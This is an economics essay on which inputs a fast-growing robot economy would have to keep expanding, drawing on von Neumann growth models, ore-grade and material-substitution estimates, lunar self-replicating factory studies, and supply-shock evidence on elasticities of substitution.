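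A good can be an input to its own production and still be non-basic. On an economics mailing list, Cottrell (2005) asked whether racehorses would be an example, and they seem to fit. Breeders need racehorses, feed and stables to produce more racehorses, but steelworks don't use racehorses, so slow breeding doesn't limit steel output.

Von Neumann excluded such cases from his proof by assuming that every process uses or makes at least a trace of every good. He did this to get a single expansion factor, since otherwise the economy might "break up into disconnected parts". John Kemeny, Oskar Morgenstern and Gerald Thompson dropped that assumption in 1956, and David Gale developed the theory further in 1960. QuantEcon's programming lecture *Von Neumann Growth Model (and a Generalization)* uses Gale's test for whether part of an economy can grow by itself. A set of goods is independent if the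 economy can produce all of them without using any goods from outside the set.

An economy that contains such parts can have several growth rates. In *Computation of Expansion Rates for the Generalized von Neumann Model*, Hamburger, Thompson and Weil (1966) explain that the number of rates is finite and that the parts can share some goods. They also warn that a search for the highest rate may find the wrong part. If rabbits need only rabbits and multiply faster than any other good, the search returns what they call the "rabbit rate", although a planner may care more about a slower-growing part whose goods are more useful.

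A calculation for robots could go wrong in the same way, but this is unlikely. If robots and computers do the work in every industry, every process depends on the inputs needed to make them. A part of the economy could grow separately only if it needed no labour and no computing. Binder builds this dependence into his tables by adding computing to every industry in proportion to the labour it replaces, and robots in proportion to the physical labour they replace.

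### The self-reproducing core

We can find which inputs a robot economy has to reproduce by starting from a robot and the computers that control it and following the dependency graph backwards. Everything this search reaches belongs to the self-reproducing core, the set of inputs needed directly or indirectly to make more of one another. Products it never reaches are outside the core.

The core of inputs that must grow is smaller than today's economy. Von Neumann's model treats workers' food as an input to the process that employs them, like coal, so an economy that runs on human labour has to reproduce farms, kitchens and housing. When robots replace the workers, food no longer belongs to the core, and robots, chips and the electricity they use are added. Binder's fastest-growing economy devotes about 37 percent of its output to construction and machinery, compared with less than 6 percent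 in the United States today.

A product makes the core larger only if the core uses it. Hospital beds contain steel, for example, but steelworks don't use them. The commenter on LessWrong expected a self-sufficient industrial economy to be enormous because almost everything is close to steel, concrete or copper wire in the graph. If he meant that almost everything contains steel, his conclusion does not follow.

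However, the core is much larger than the set of inputs that are binding at the start. Reducers may be scarce in the first year while steel is plentiful, but both are in the core. Once growth is balanced and the spare capacity is gone, nearly every core input is binding, because losing some of it would reduce output. The main exceptions are surplus by-products like sawdust. The turnpike theorem, which concerns the best route from one set of stocks to another, gives a reason to expect that an economy growing fast for a long period would spend most of that period near the proportions of balanced growth.

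Input-output tables make the core look larger than it is. The appendix to *The AI Industrial Explosion* claims that every sector has a positive output on the fastest path. The Perron-Frobenius theorem guarantees this only if every sector supplies every other, directly or indirectly. That may well be true of Binder's 400 sectors, since businesses buy a little of almost everything, but it would be false in a graph of individual products. Some business purchases reflect habit or competition between firms. Binder bases a data centre's inputs on what today's operators buy, including advertising, and keeps such services because data centres "still consume them". A robot economy could presumably run its computers without advertising. Counting such purchases lowers the growth rate he finds.

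The tables also measure inputs in dollars. Hamburger and colleagues applied the model to American tables for 1919 to 1947, with only nine industries. They pointed out that the model requires data in physical units and doubted that anyone would ever collect it. In dollars, a seal that every machine needs and a statue that a few offices buy can look the same.

### Designs that one copy can serve

Repeated doubling does not multiply the need for designs. Every gearbox plant needs the drawings for its gearboxes, but a hundred plants can work from the same drawings as one, so the need for further copies is close to zero. The all-inputs argument assumes that doubling multiplies the need for every required input. Designs are an exception, so its assumption of constant returns fails.

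The growth equation can't properly distinguish a gearbox drawing, which production can't continue without, from a statue, which it can. Neither adds anything to *A* or *B*, because one more gearbox takes no more drawing and nothing uses the statue. The rule that growth requires more of every core input therefore applies only to inputs whose use rises with output.

The same control software can be copied to run any number of robots, but more robots need more computers to run it. Binder estimates that one eight-processor server can replace about 130 workers and costs $425,000, including its share of the building, cooling and power supply. At that rate, ten times as much labour takes ten times as many servers.

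His capital figures come from BEA's tables for equipment and structures, so they leave out the value of stored designs. But the data centre's inputs still include computer services, in a fixed proportion to its output. Where payments for these services are licence fees for existing software, the model treats software that can be copied as if each data centre used it up. A growing economy may also need research into new designs, for instance to process poorer ore, but that research need not double whenever steel output does.

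### Land and ore

Most factories and mines need more land as they expand, but no industry can make more than a trivial amount of it. The growth equation has no row for land, which amounts to assuming, as von Neumann did, that natural factors can expand without limit.

If robot industry starts on a thousandth of the world's land, it runs out of land within ten doublings, just as robot makers would run out of bearings. Taller factories would delay this, but people would probably object long before the land ran out. Since land can't expand, the rule that every required input must eventually grow is better read, for land, as a limit on how long this kind of growth can last.

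Ore in the ground and mined ore are different goods. Mining companies can build more mines, so the supply of mined ore can grow along with the rest of the core, even though the deposits only shrink. As the rich deposits run out, miners have to dig up and crush more rock for each tonne of metal, which takes more machinery. This raises the mining entries in *B* and lowers *g* in the growth equation.

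Binder works through the example of copper, whose average ore grade has fallen from about 2 percent in 1900 to about 0.5 percent now. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's capital stock would require mining roughly as much copper as people have mined so far. He estimates that in an economy twice as large as today's, the ore at the margin would hold about 0.37 percent copper. In one five times as large, it would hold about 0.25 percent, and each tonne of copper would take about twice as much mining capital as it does now.

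After 3.3 doublings, when the economy is ten times today's size, the copper ore grade would be near 0.15 percent. Below roughly 0.1 percent, copper no longer forms separate mineral grains that a mill can sort out. Its atoms are scattered through ordinary rock, and extracting them takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Iron has no such barrier, and a tenfold increase in iron mining would raise the capital needed per tonne by at most 40 percent.

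For roughly the first three doublings, ore supports a mild form of the all-inputs argument. Mines have to grow somewhat faster than output, but Binder finds that poorer metal ores lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 per year. After those doublings, the answer for copper depends on whether engineers can use less of it.

### Structures with room to spare

Roads, ports and water mains last for decades, and many of them could carry more than they do. They are in the core, because steelworks need roads, but the economy doesn't have to expand them right away.

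Binder assumes that public infrastructure grows along with everything else. To the capital that industry needs, he adds $4.9 trillion of highways, $1.5 trillion of water and sewage systems, and $0.7 trillion of publicly owned power utilities, which raises the total from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion. If driverless trucks could spread freight over the whole night, the existing highways might be enough for a doubling or two, and growth in that period could be faster than his equation allows. Power has less slack, because American utilities already run at about 73 percent of capacity, which leaves room for less than half a doubling.

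In the economy with two goods, a stock of empty buildings allows growth of 2.5 per year for a while. Suppose the machine makers start with four times the structures they need. By putting all their output into more machines, they can quadruple output in 0.55 years, whereas balanced growth would have multiplied it by only 1.74. Then the buildings are full. To add more, the owners have to move machines and floor space from making machines to making structures, and the fastest growth they can sustain is again 1 per year.

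Road builders would do better to start before the existing roads run out of space. If the economy doubles every year and they wait until the roads are full, they have to lay as much road in the next year as the whole existing network. That requires pavers, quarries and cement works, which also take time to build. The road network can stay the same length through several years of fast growth, but the industry that builds it has to start expanding before the roads do.

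## Replacing, designing out or importing an input

The list of core inputs depends on today's production methods, which engineers can change. They can replace a scarce metal with a common one, leave out equipment that only human workers needed, or buy a difficult part from someone else. Any of these changes can end a robot economy's need to make ever more of an input, but more often it removes most of that need rather than all of it.

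If engineers design out only part of an input, use of the rest still doubles each time output doubles. Suppose the supply of copper is fixed and engineers cut the copper in each machine to a fraction *s* of its original amount. The supply then lasts for log₂(1/*s*) more doublings. Halving the copper gains one doubling, removing 90 percent gains 3.3, and removing 99 percent gains 6.6. The need for more copper ends for good only if *s* falls to zero.

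### Aluminium for copper

Binder considers copper the metal for which falling ore grades matter most, and aluminium its main replacement. Aluminium conducts 61 percent as well as copper for the same cross-section and has a third of the density. An aluminium cable that carries the same current therefore has about 1.6 times the cross-section and half the weight. Power companies already use aluminium for most overhead lines. Binder estimates that motors and transformers with aluminium windings are roughly 1.3 times as large and heavy as copper ones, although a reader of his post thought they would usually be lighter. The extra size hardly matters for a transformer in a field, but it could rule aluminium out in a robot's finger.

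Aluminium makes up about 8 percent of the earth's crust, so ore is unlikely to run short, but smelting it takes a lot of electricity, roughly 15 megawatt-hours per tonne. An aluminium conductor weighs about half as much as a copper one that carries the same current, so replacing all 23 million tonnes of copper that the world mines in a year would take about 170 terawatt-hours, less than 1 percent of the electricity the world generates. But the smelters and their power supply would then have to double along with the rest of the robot economy.

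In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, Binder designs a solar power system for the fastest possible reproduction. He uses aluminium instead of copper for the long-distance lines, but smelting aluminium takes nearly 30 percent of the energy needed to build a version with storage and 1,000 kilometres of transmission. The collecting cables and converter windings still use copper. By his figures, a system that supplied the world's present 18 terawatts would contain 15.9 million tonnes of it, and the 1.5 billion tonnes he lists as copper resources would allow between six and seven doublings of that system. He writes that copper would become a limit only once panels covered most of the world's land. Reaching that point would take more than eight doublings, so his claim holds only if miners also find the copper that geologists expect in undiscovered deposits.

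Other replacements have bigger drawbacks. Ferrite magnets need no rare earths, but Binder puts their energy product, a measure of magnetic strength, at about a tenth that of the neodymium magnets in compact motors. A material can also be worth replacing because it is slow to make. Silicon carbide makes the best switches for power converters, but its crystals grow too slowly for an economy that doubles in weeks or months. Binder uses ordinary silicon instead, which makes the converter's core 2.7 times as heavy.

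### Oil, caesium and iodine

Binder estimates that people have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels of oil and could recover roughly 1,500 billion more. He attributes about a third of past consumption, or 500 billion barrels, to building the factories, roads and machines that now exist. Quadrupling this capital stock would take another 1,500 billion barrels if builders kept using oil as they do today, leaving none for ordinary uses such as driving and heating.

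Oil at today's rate of use therefore allows at most two doublings. Chemical plants can make liquid fuel from natural gas or coal, which would postpone the limit. Binder expects gas to become a serious constraint when the economy is eight to ten times its present size, about one doubling later. Coal would last much longer, but burning that much would be catastrophic for the climate.

Electrification could end the need for oil as a fuel. To model this, Binder removes fossil fuels from every industry's purchases and adds one unit of electricity for every three units of fuel energy, because electric motors waste less than engines. Electricity demand rises by 42 percent, and the solar panels, wind turbines and batteries that supply it take more capital per unit of power than today's generators. Oil wells leave the core, but the industries that make panels and batteries must grow. Plastics, including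 the films in Binder's panels, would still use some oil, gas or coal, but panels on all the world's land would use only about 2 percent of the carbon in known fossil reserves.

A large enough system of those panels would create its own shortage by exhausting the known reserves of both caesium and iodine. Each panel is a plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre, held to the ground with steel staples. Its light-absorbing layers are only half a micrometre thick, but they are made of perovskite, a family of crystals that in this design contains both elements.

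| Element | Needed for 18 terawatts (million tonnes) | Needed for 100 terawatts | World reserves |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Caesium | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.19 or less |
| Iodine | 1.6 | 9.1 | 6.3 |
| Tin | 0.22 | 1.2 | 6.0 |

Caesium would run out at about 60 terawatts and iodine at about 70, both before power supply had doubled twice. These figures don't count replacement panels, and each panel lasts only a year. Even a system that stayed at 18 terawatts would use up the iodine reserves in about four years unless recyclers recovered most of the iodine from old panels.

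Seawater and other sources hold at least 90 billion tonnes of iodine, over 160 times as much as solar panels covering all the world's land would contain. Extracting this iodine costs more, but there is enough of it to end the shortage for solar panels. Caesium has no comparable source, so Binder relies on designing it out. He thinks perovskite cells without caesium should be possible.

Forethought guesses that resource constraints will not stop an industrial explosion, because resource shortages have never capped economic growth. People used materials more efficiently, replaced them or improved mining. That record is encouraging, but it comes from slower economies. An economy growing 3 percent a year takes 47 years to double twice, which gives engineers plenty of time to develop a new solar cell and build factories for it. If output doubles every year, they have two years. AI researchers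 could shorten development, but the new factories would still take time to build.

### Work without workers

Some inputs need no replacement once the workers have gone. A mining company, for example, buys lunches for its staff, runs a payroll system and keeps an office for its managers. Input-output tables record these as costs of producing ore.

Binder goes through the American tables row by row to remove such costs. He cuts or keeps most rows whole, depending on whether the purchases serve people or production. The tables combine rent for offices and warehouses, so he divides each industry's rent according to the buildings it uses. He cuts only part of the spending on lawyers, accountants and management consultants, since a firm without staff still needs audits and decisions about investment. He calls the fraction a crude estimate.

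Binder then does the same for buildings and equipment. He removes offices and shops entirely. He keeps warehouses, process plants and vehicles, but cuts their cost by 10 percent as a rough allowance for everything in them that serves people, such as locker rooms and driver's cabs. Most of the savings come from offices, owned or rented. He is more confident in this change than in any other change to production methods he considers.

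A robot economy can stop expanding its supply of offices because it no longer needs them. Steel and concrete remain in the core, since factories also use them. A 10 percent cut in the use of an input only delays the need to expand its supply. If a truck without a cab takes a tenth less steel, that has the same effect on truck production as about a seventh of a doubling in steel supply. It also requires trucks that drive themselves, because a humanoid robot at the wheel would still need a seat and a windscreen.

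### Methods from 1947

Binder also looks for equipment that a robot economy could do without by returning to older production methods. Since the 1940s, American manufacturers have saved labour by installing more and better machinery. If robots make labour cheap, some of that machinery is no longer worth building. He imagines a steel mill from 1947 with fifty workers and one from 2017 with five. The older mill may be the better choice if it needs less capital per tonne.

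To test this, he combines American tables from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. He treats each year as an island with its own production methods. The islands can trade goods that have changed little, such as aluminium and electricity, but each must provide its own construction and business services. Only the 2017 island can make robots and computers, which it ships to the others. For each tradable good, an optimisation program then picks the island that can make it most cheaply for a growing economy.

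An island has to use methods from the same year throughout, so a 1972 aluminium smelter has to be paired with buildings and law firms from 1972. This prevents the program from combining the most efficient features of incompatible factories. Binder finds only 97 of the 398 industries similar enough to compare. He uses physical units such as tonnes and kilowatt-hours for the most reliable comparisons, but for the least reliable he has to use sales adjusted for inflation, which can count a better product as a larger quantity.

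The program assigns much of heavy industry to methods from the oldest tables and most machinery to those from 1987. The older methods use less capital but more labour per tonne of metal, and robots and computers now supply that labour. Older methods can therefore take some modern equipment out of the core only by adding more robots to it. They make growth easier, but the economy must still expand the inputs that are left.

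### What the lunar factory would import

A robot economy can also buy a part instead of making it, if someone else will sell it. Engineers who study self-replicating machines use "closure" to mean the share of its parts and materials that a system makes itself.

In 1980 a NASA summer study designed a factory that would build more of itself from lunar soil. The resulting chapter, *Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), describes a 100-ton "seed" that robots would unpack on the Moon. Mining robots would bring in soil, chemical plants would separate its elements, and other machines would make and assemble the parts under a roof of solar cells.

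The team designed around a provisional replication time of one year and estimated how heavy each subsystem had to be to produce 100 tons of factory a year. The estimates totaled 63 to 146 tons, which is consistent with a 100-ton seed, but the team described the component figures as crude.

In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), Freitas and Merkle compare the factory's one-year replication time with those of 126 species and eight other artificial systems, some built and some only proposed. They describe the factory as close to the general trend, but their formula gives about ten years for a replicator of 100 tons. Both figures are weak evidence about factories, because the one-year figure was an assumption and the ten-year figure comes from a trend drawn mostly through living things.

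The NASA chapter's closure figure of 90 to 96 percent comes from earlier studies of space factories that did not copy themselves. The other 4 to 10 percent would be "vitamin parts" from Earth, meaning light, hard-to-make items such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

For chemical elements, the team did make their own calculation of how much soil the factory must process to obtain enough of each element for one kilogram of new factory. They divided the element's share of the factory by its share of the soil, and then by the fraction that the chemical plant recovers, which they took to be 93 percent. Lunar soil is 13.2 percent iron and about 14 parts per million copper. For each kilogram of a machine that is half iron and 1 percent copper, the factory must process four kilograms of soil to get the iron, but about 750 kilograms to get the copper.

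The study's design uses only 18 elements, and 45 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory would supply them all. A factory using the 84 elements of American industry would need nearly 3,000 kilograms. Yet in both cases, 2 to 14 kilograms are enough for over 90 percent closure. The team concluded that importing the last 5 to 10 percent may be cheaper. Replacing copper with aluminium would also help, because lunar soil is almost 7 percent aluminium.

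A robot economy that has all the elements it needs may still be unable to make some parts. Making each missing part requires another machine, which may also contain missing parts. If each missing part adds an average of *m* new ones to the list, the list grows to 1/(1 − *m*) times its original length. It doubles if *m* = 0.5, becomes 20 times as long if *m* = 0.95, and never ends if *m* is 1 or more. The list does end somewhere, because factories in the existing economy already make all the machines that factories use. But the NASA team considered the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy unknown.

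### Four percent of a growing total

Suppose each 100-ton lunar factory builds one copy of itself a year and imports 4 percent of the copy's mass from Earth. The first copy needs four tons of imports.

| Doublings completed | Factories at work | New factories that year (tons) | Imports at 4% (tons) | Imports at 10% (tons) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 4 | 10 |
| 5 | 32 | 3,200 | 128 | 320 |
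| 10 | 1,024 | 102,400 | 4,096 | 10,240 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 105 million | 4.2 million | 10.5 million |

Imports double every year, just as the factories do. At 96 percent closure, the cargo is 25 times lighter than complete factories would be, but after 4.6 years of doubling, the yearly shipments are as heavy as the original seed and still growing at the same rate. Suppliers on Earth, rather than the factories themselves, have to expand production of the imported microchips and bearings.

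To hold their imports at four tons a year, the factories would have to halve the import share with every doubling, from 4 percent to 2 and then to 1. After ten doublings, the share would have to be about 0.004 percent. The calculation for lunar soil suggests that the later cuts would be harder, because the last part of closure required 10 to 1,000 times as much raw material.

*Are Self Replicating Machines Feasible*, a later paper on lunar machines, sets a stricter standard, requiring a self-replicating factory to make nearly all of its parts and all the tools for making them. A system has to meet this standard if it must keep doubling on its own, but not if it has to double only a few times and has a willing supplier.

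An import's share of total weight also understates how much work the supplier does. Freitas and Merkle quote an engineer, Friedman, who points out that a few ounces of microchips require many tons of manufacturing equipment. A young lunar factory can sensibly import the chips and leave that equipment on Earth. But if the chips later have to be made on the Moon, the factory must add machinery weighing thousands of times as much as the chips it imported.

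### The Autofac

An engineer's proposal on LessWrong starts on Earth, where the rest of industry is nearby. It describes the Autofac, a metal shed that would be a one-metre cube, weigh about 50 kilograms and be full of robot arms and small machine tools. An AI in a distant data centre would control it. Its owner would supply 60 kilograms of steel castings, electronics and other parts, and the Autofac would use them to build a copy of itself in about five weeks.

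The engineer bases the five weeks on an ordinary machine shop, which he thinks one machinist could reproduce in about a year. He assumes that tools at a fifth of normal size work five times as fast, and that robots get four times as much done because they never rest. He then doubles the time because robots are clumsier, which gives a tenth of a year.

By weight, the inputs are 92 percent steel, 6 percent lubricant and cutting fluid, and 2 percent everything else, including the electronics. Under the plan, Autofacs would build their own steel mills and wind turbines, but a "starter pack" of about one kilogram per machine would still come from outside. The engineer imagines a thousand Autofacs on Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic after one year and a billion after three.

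A billion starter packs weigh only a million tonnes, but half of them would have to arrive in the last five weeks, a rate of more than five billion a year. If each pack held two cameras, Autofacs would need over ten billion cameras a year at that rate, and the world now makes seven billion. Autofacs would also need computers in the data centre to control them, which the 2 percent doesn't include.

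Several commenters objected that the plan includes little detail about these parts. One thought the engineer underestimated how much effort goes into the starter pack compared with the steelwork. This commenter also thought that a version with imported electronics and remote human operators had been technically possible for decades, but could not compete on cost. The engineer replied that the other inputs are a small share by weight, though far more valuable per kilogram than steel.

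The engineer and a critic also disagreed about cutting tools. The engineer would make bits from hardened steel, which an Autofac can soften, reshape and harden again, instead of importing carbide ones. The critic answered that this high-speed steel also contains uncommon metals, and that industry uses carbide and plastics because they work out cheaper. Each simplification reduces imports but tends to make the machine less productive. The engineer accepts some loss of efficiency because he wants to copy the machine quickly. That is reasonable only if the simpler machine, despite working more slowly, still takes less time to copy.

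### When buying is enough

A robot economy can import an input instead of producing it as long as the economy is small relative to its suppliers. A thousand Autofacs could buy their cameras without noticeably affecting the camera industry, but a billion could not.

How long a robot economy can rely on importing a part depends partly on the share of world output it buys at the start. It might begin by buying a millionth of the world's screws. It could then double about 20 times before it needed all of them, even if screw makers did not expand. If it begins with a tenth of the most advanced chips, it can double only a little more than three times. Suppliers can extend this period by expanding, but once the robot economy is their main customer, they have to grow as fast as it does. Whoever owns the chip plants and the factories that equip them, both then have to double along with the robots.

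## Cheap inputs that nothing can replace

Robots and the factories that make them use thousands of inputs that cost next to nothing, such as seals, connectors, greases, glues and filters. A growing robot economy has to expand the supply of each one unless it can redesign its machines to do without it or keep buying it from outside. Each is cheap to reproduce, but a shortage of any one could idle machines worth thousands of times as much. Their low cost is therefore reassuring only if spending money can reliably prevent shortages.

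### Sales as a measure of importance

In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten published a theorem about how a change in one industry affects a whole economy. Let λ be an industry's sales divided by GDP, and let its productivity be the amount it makes from given inputs. In a competitive economy, for a small change,

percentage change in total output = λ × percentage change in the industry's productivity

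Suppose the sales of connector makers equal 0.1 percent of GDP. If they get 1 percent less output from the same inputs, total output falls by 0.001 percent. This is true regardless of how many industries use connectors or whether anything can replace them.

Buyers order connectors until one more is worth only its price to them. When supply falls by 1 percent, they give up the uses they value least and lose roughly what they would have paid for those connectors.

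However, the price of the last connector is a poor guide to the value of the rest. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, compare Walmart with electricity production, which each have sales of about 4 percent of American GDP. By Hulten's theorem, the same small productivity loss would do equal damage in either. But a large loss in electricity would do far more damage than a large loss at Walmart, because shoppers can go to another store while most factories can't run without power.

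The difference depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. When an input's price doubles relative to other inputs, its relative use falls by half at an elasticity of 1, by 29 percent at 0.5, and by 13 percent at 0.2. At zero, users can't cut one input without cutting the others in proportion. When the elasticity is below 1, a shortage raises the price by a larger percentage than it lowers the quantity, so spending on the input rises, and each further loss does more damage than the one before.

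For a large shock, Baqaee and Farhi therefore replace the initial sales share with the average of the shares before and after. They apply this to the oil crises of the 1970s, when the price of crude rose from $3.50 a barrel in 1972 to a peak of $37 in 1980. World spending on crude oil rose from 1.8 percent of world GDP in 1972 to 7.6 percent in 1979. Oil production fell about 13 percent short of trend over the crisis years. The estimated loss of world output is 0.23 percent with the 1972 share and 0.61 percent, about 2.6 times as much, with the average share of 4.7 percent. Baqaee and Farhi acknowledge that the size of the shock is debatable, but the ratio between the two estimates does not depend on it.

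If every industry had needed oil in strict proportion to its output, 13 percent less oil would have meant 13 percent less output, far more than even the larger estimate. Users evidently found ways to save oil, and spending on it had returned to its earlier share of world GDP by 1986. Still, if the shortfall alone caused the rise in spending, the elasticity of substitution during the crisis was only about 0.08. A robot economy that kept doubling while the supply of one input stayed fixed would soon face a shortfall much larger than 13 percent.

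### How far output can outgrow one input

Suppose the supply of one input never grows, while everything else becomes as plentiful as anyone likes. If the elasticity of substitution σ is constant and below 1, and the input starts with a share *s* of total cost, output can grow at most by a factor of

(1/*s*)^(σ/(1 − σ))

The table applies this formula to one input that makes up 0.1 percent of cost, and to a hundred such inputs that together make up 10 percent, none of which grows.

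| Elasticity of substitution | Limit with one fixed input (0.1% of cost) | Doublings | Limit with a hundred (10% of cost) | Doublings |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.6 | 31,600 times | 14.9 | 32 times | 5.0 |
| 0.4 | 100 times | 6.6 | 4.6 times | 2.2 |
| 0.2 | 5.6 times | 2.5 | 1.8 times | 0.8 |
| 0.03 | 1.24 times | 0.3 | 1.07 times | 0.1 |

At an elasticity of 0.4 or more, a single input with a small cost share can stay fixed for years before it holds back output much. At 0.03, output can rise by less than a quarter, and a share ten times smaller would raise that limit only to a third. At 1 or more, there is no limit. The right-hand columns show that many minor inputs can together seriously limit output even when each would be harmless alone.

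Economists call models of this kind weak-link models, because the slowest-growing input has more and more influence on the total. One example is Jones and Tonetti's model of automation, in which the tasks that machines can't do hold back the rest. Baqaee and Farhi provide some evidence from American history. Total productivity rose by 68 percent between 1948 and 2014, but the same improvements within industries would have raised it by 87 percent if each industry had kept its 1948 share of sales. It rose less because industries with slow productivity growth took up a rising share of the economy, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease.

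Industries with slow productivity growth reduced overall US productivity growth by about a fifth over 66 years, but growth continued. That is mildly encouraging for a robot economy, but the productivity gaps between American industries widened slowly. If robot output doubles every year while the supply of one input stays fixed, output per unit of that input will have to rise about a thousandfold in a decade.

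### When parts stop arriving

The limits depend heavily on the elasticity. Some of the best evidence on its value for ordinary factory inputs comes from disasters that suddenly cut off supplies.

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami struck north-east Japan, and Japanese manufacturing output dropped by roughly 15 percentage points within a month. In *Input Linkages and the Transmission of Shocks*, Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar (2015) studied how the disaster affected the American subsidiaries of Japanese companies. Parts and materials from Japan made up about 22 percent of these subsidiaries' input costs, compared with 1 percent for other firms. They compared the subsidiaries with other multinationals in the United States, weighted to match them in size and industry.

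The economists had no monthly output figures for most firms, so they used exports to Canada and Mexico as a stand-in. By May, the subsidiaries' exports were 53 percent below their earlier trend. The economists checked this measure against car plants, which do have monthly production data. Production at the Japanese-owned plants was almost 60 percent below trend in May and returned to near normal by September.

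The subsidiaries' output fell by about the same percentage as their imports of parts and materials. They still had their American workers, buildings and suppliers, but couldn't use them to make up for the missing imports. Boehm and colleagues then estimated elasticities of substitution from data on about 550 firms, including some without a Japanese parent. For the Japanese subsidiaries, the elasticity was 0.2 between Japanese and other materials, and 0.03 between materials and the combination of labour and capital. The other firms could switch materials more easily, with elasticities of 0.42 to 0.62. In the 2019 journal version, Boehm and colleagues describe the subsidiaries' production as close to the fixed-proportions, or Leontief, case.

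The earthquake is evidence that many firms had at least one essential part among their Japanese inputs, but not of how many they had. Losing a shipment of a hundred kinds of parts stops the assembly line whether one of them is essential or all hundred are, so we can't conclude that nearly every imported part was essential.

In *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*, Barrot and Sauvagnat traced how natural disasters that hit individual suppliers affected those suppliers' customers. The customers lost substantial output, especially when the supplier made specific inputs, meaning ones that are hard to get elsewhere, which suggests that these are the dangerous inputs to lose. The losses also spread to the customers' other suppliers, which should have gained orders if customers could easily have replaced what they had lost.

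A part's price is a poor guide to whether losing it can stop production. Losing a supplier of ordinary bolts is less dangerous than losing the only firm that makes an equally cheap seal with an unusual shape, because many other factories can supply the bolts. In a VoxEU column about their study, Barrot and Sauvagnat say they would expect similar results when the supplier is a division of the same company. If they are right, bringing all of a robot economy's suppliers under one owner would not solve the problem, although using more standard parts could reduce it.

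*Production networks and epidemic spreading* (Pichler et al., 2020) models the British economy during the Covid-19 pandemic and tries to identify essential inputs directly. It uses ratings by analysts at the research firm IHS Markit, who classed each industry's inputs as critical, important or non-critical. In the model, an industry stops at once if it runs out of a critical input but can carry on without a non-critical one. A cement works, for instance, can't run without limestone but can manage for months without advertising.

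*In and out of lockdown* (2021) compares five rules for what happens when inputs run short. Under the strictest, an industry needs every input in fixed proportions. Under the loosest, any input can replace any other, and the three rules in between use the analysts' ratings. An industry's output is then the smallest of what its available workers can make, what its stocks of inputs allow, and what customers want. Input shortages are most likely to limit output under the strictest rule and least likely under the loosest.

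If the analysts are right, treating an input-output table as a list of fixed requirements exaggerates how many inputs can stop production in the short run if they are missing. But the analysts rated whole industries, so they could class electronics as critical to machine building without knowing which of several thousand electronic parts a given machine needs to run.

### Months and years

These studies mostly concern sudden losses that lasted months. A robot economy would have to expand its inputs over years, which makes some inputs less of a problem and others more of one.

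Engineers can usually do more to replace a part or material if they have a few years. They can redesign a gearbox around a standard seal, test a different grease, or help a second supplier learn to make a part. A car plant that had lost its Japanese parts had no time for any of this. Boehm and colleagues caution that an elasticity of substitution depends on the time horizon and the nature of the shock.

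Baqaee (2025), in *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy*, reports some longer-run evidence from Belgium. When Belgian manufacturers lose 1 percent of their suppliers, they keep producing, but their costs per unit rise by around 0.3 percent and the increase persists. However, losing a supplier is usually a smaller problem than losing an input, because if one screw maker closes, others still sell screws. Baqaee and Farhi similarly distinguish between firms within an industry, which tend to be substitutes for one another, and the products of different industries, which tend to be complements.

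Machines and buildings matter more over years than over months. A gearbox plant can keep up its output for six months without new grinding machines, so they would seem unimportant in a study of a six-month disruption, even though the plant needs many more of them to expand. Boehm and colleagues assumed that no firm changed its stock of machines and buildings in the six months after the earthquake. That assumption suits their purpose, but it means we can't learn much from their results about the inputs that expansion depends on most.

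Baqaee gives the example of a model of an American trade war in which long-run consumption falls by 0.6 percent if the capital stock stays fixed. It can fall by 2.6 percent when the capital stock adjusts, because machines and other investment goods become more expensive and firms end up with fewer of them. The example concerns tariffs rather than shortages, but it shows that an estimate that holds capital fixed can miss most of a long-run loss.

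Short-run evidence therefore probably overstates how hard it is to replace parts and materials, and understates the importance of machines and buildings. It also comes from events that surprised firms, whereas the owners of a growing robot economy would know roughly how many seals they would need next year.

### Building too much, too early

If a robot economy uses 5,000 parts, and each independently has a 99.9 percent chance of expanding on schedule, the chance that all of them do is less than 1 percent. On average, five will be late. Nobody knows in advance which ones, so the owners need some protection for all 5,000.

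One protection is to build more capacity than anyone expects to use. Suppose the plants that make a certain seal account for 0.1 percent of the economy's capital. Building ten times as many raises the economy's total capital cost by 0.9 percent. If the economy was growing at 0.8 per year, growth falls to about 0.793, and the doubling time of a little over ten months lengthens by three days.

Baqaee and Farhi's theory leads to the same number. In a simple version of their model, people need seals and all other products in fixed proportions. If seal makers become only a tenth as productive and no workers or machines can move between industries, total output falls by 90 percent. If workers and machines can move freely, seal making takes about 1 percent of them instead of 0.1 percent, and total output falls by only 0.9 percent. So even when an input that nothing can replace becomes much harder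 to make, total output falls little if the economy can move enough resources into making it.

Long delivery times raise the true cost of an input because the money spent on it could have been growing elsewhere. Suppose the owners have to pay for seal plants two years before they can use them. At a growth rate of 0.8 per year, the same money invested elsewhere would have grown by a factor of e^(0.8 × 2) = e^1.6, or about 5, so ordering ahead multiplies the true cost of the plants by about five. If they were 0.1 percent of total cost, they become about 0.5 percent, which the economy can easily afford.

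The cost rises quickly with lead time, though. For orders five years ahead, the multiplier is e^4, or about 55, so an input's share of cost goes from 0.1 percent to 5.5 percent. The cost also rises with the number of inputs that must be ordered early or overbuilt. If inputs that together make up 5 percent of cost all require orders two years ahead, they add about 20 percent to total cost, and tenfold overbuilding of all of them would add 45 percent. An economy cannot overbuild everything, so this protection is cheap only if the troublesome inputs together make up a small share of cost.

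### Where money buys little time

If a seal plant takes two years to build, all the seals for the first two years of growth must come from plants that already exist or are under construction when growth starts. An economy growing at 0.8 per year would grow fivefold in that time, so it would need a headroom of about five in seals to avoid slowing down. Investors could order plants before capable robots exist, but they would lose money if the robots came late. The suppliers McKinsey describes are already avoiding that risk by not building production lines for humanoid parts while orders are small.

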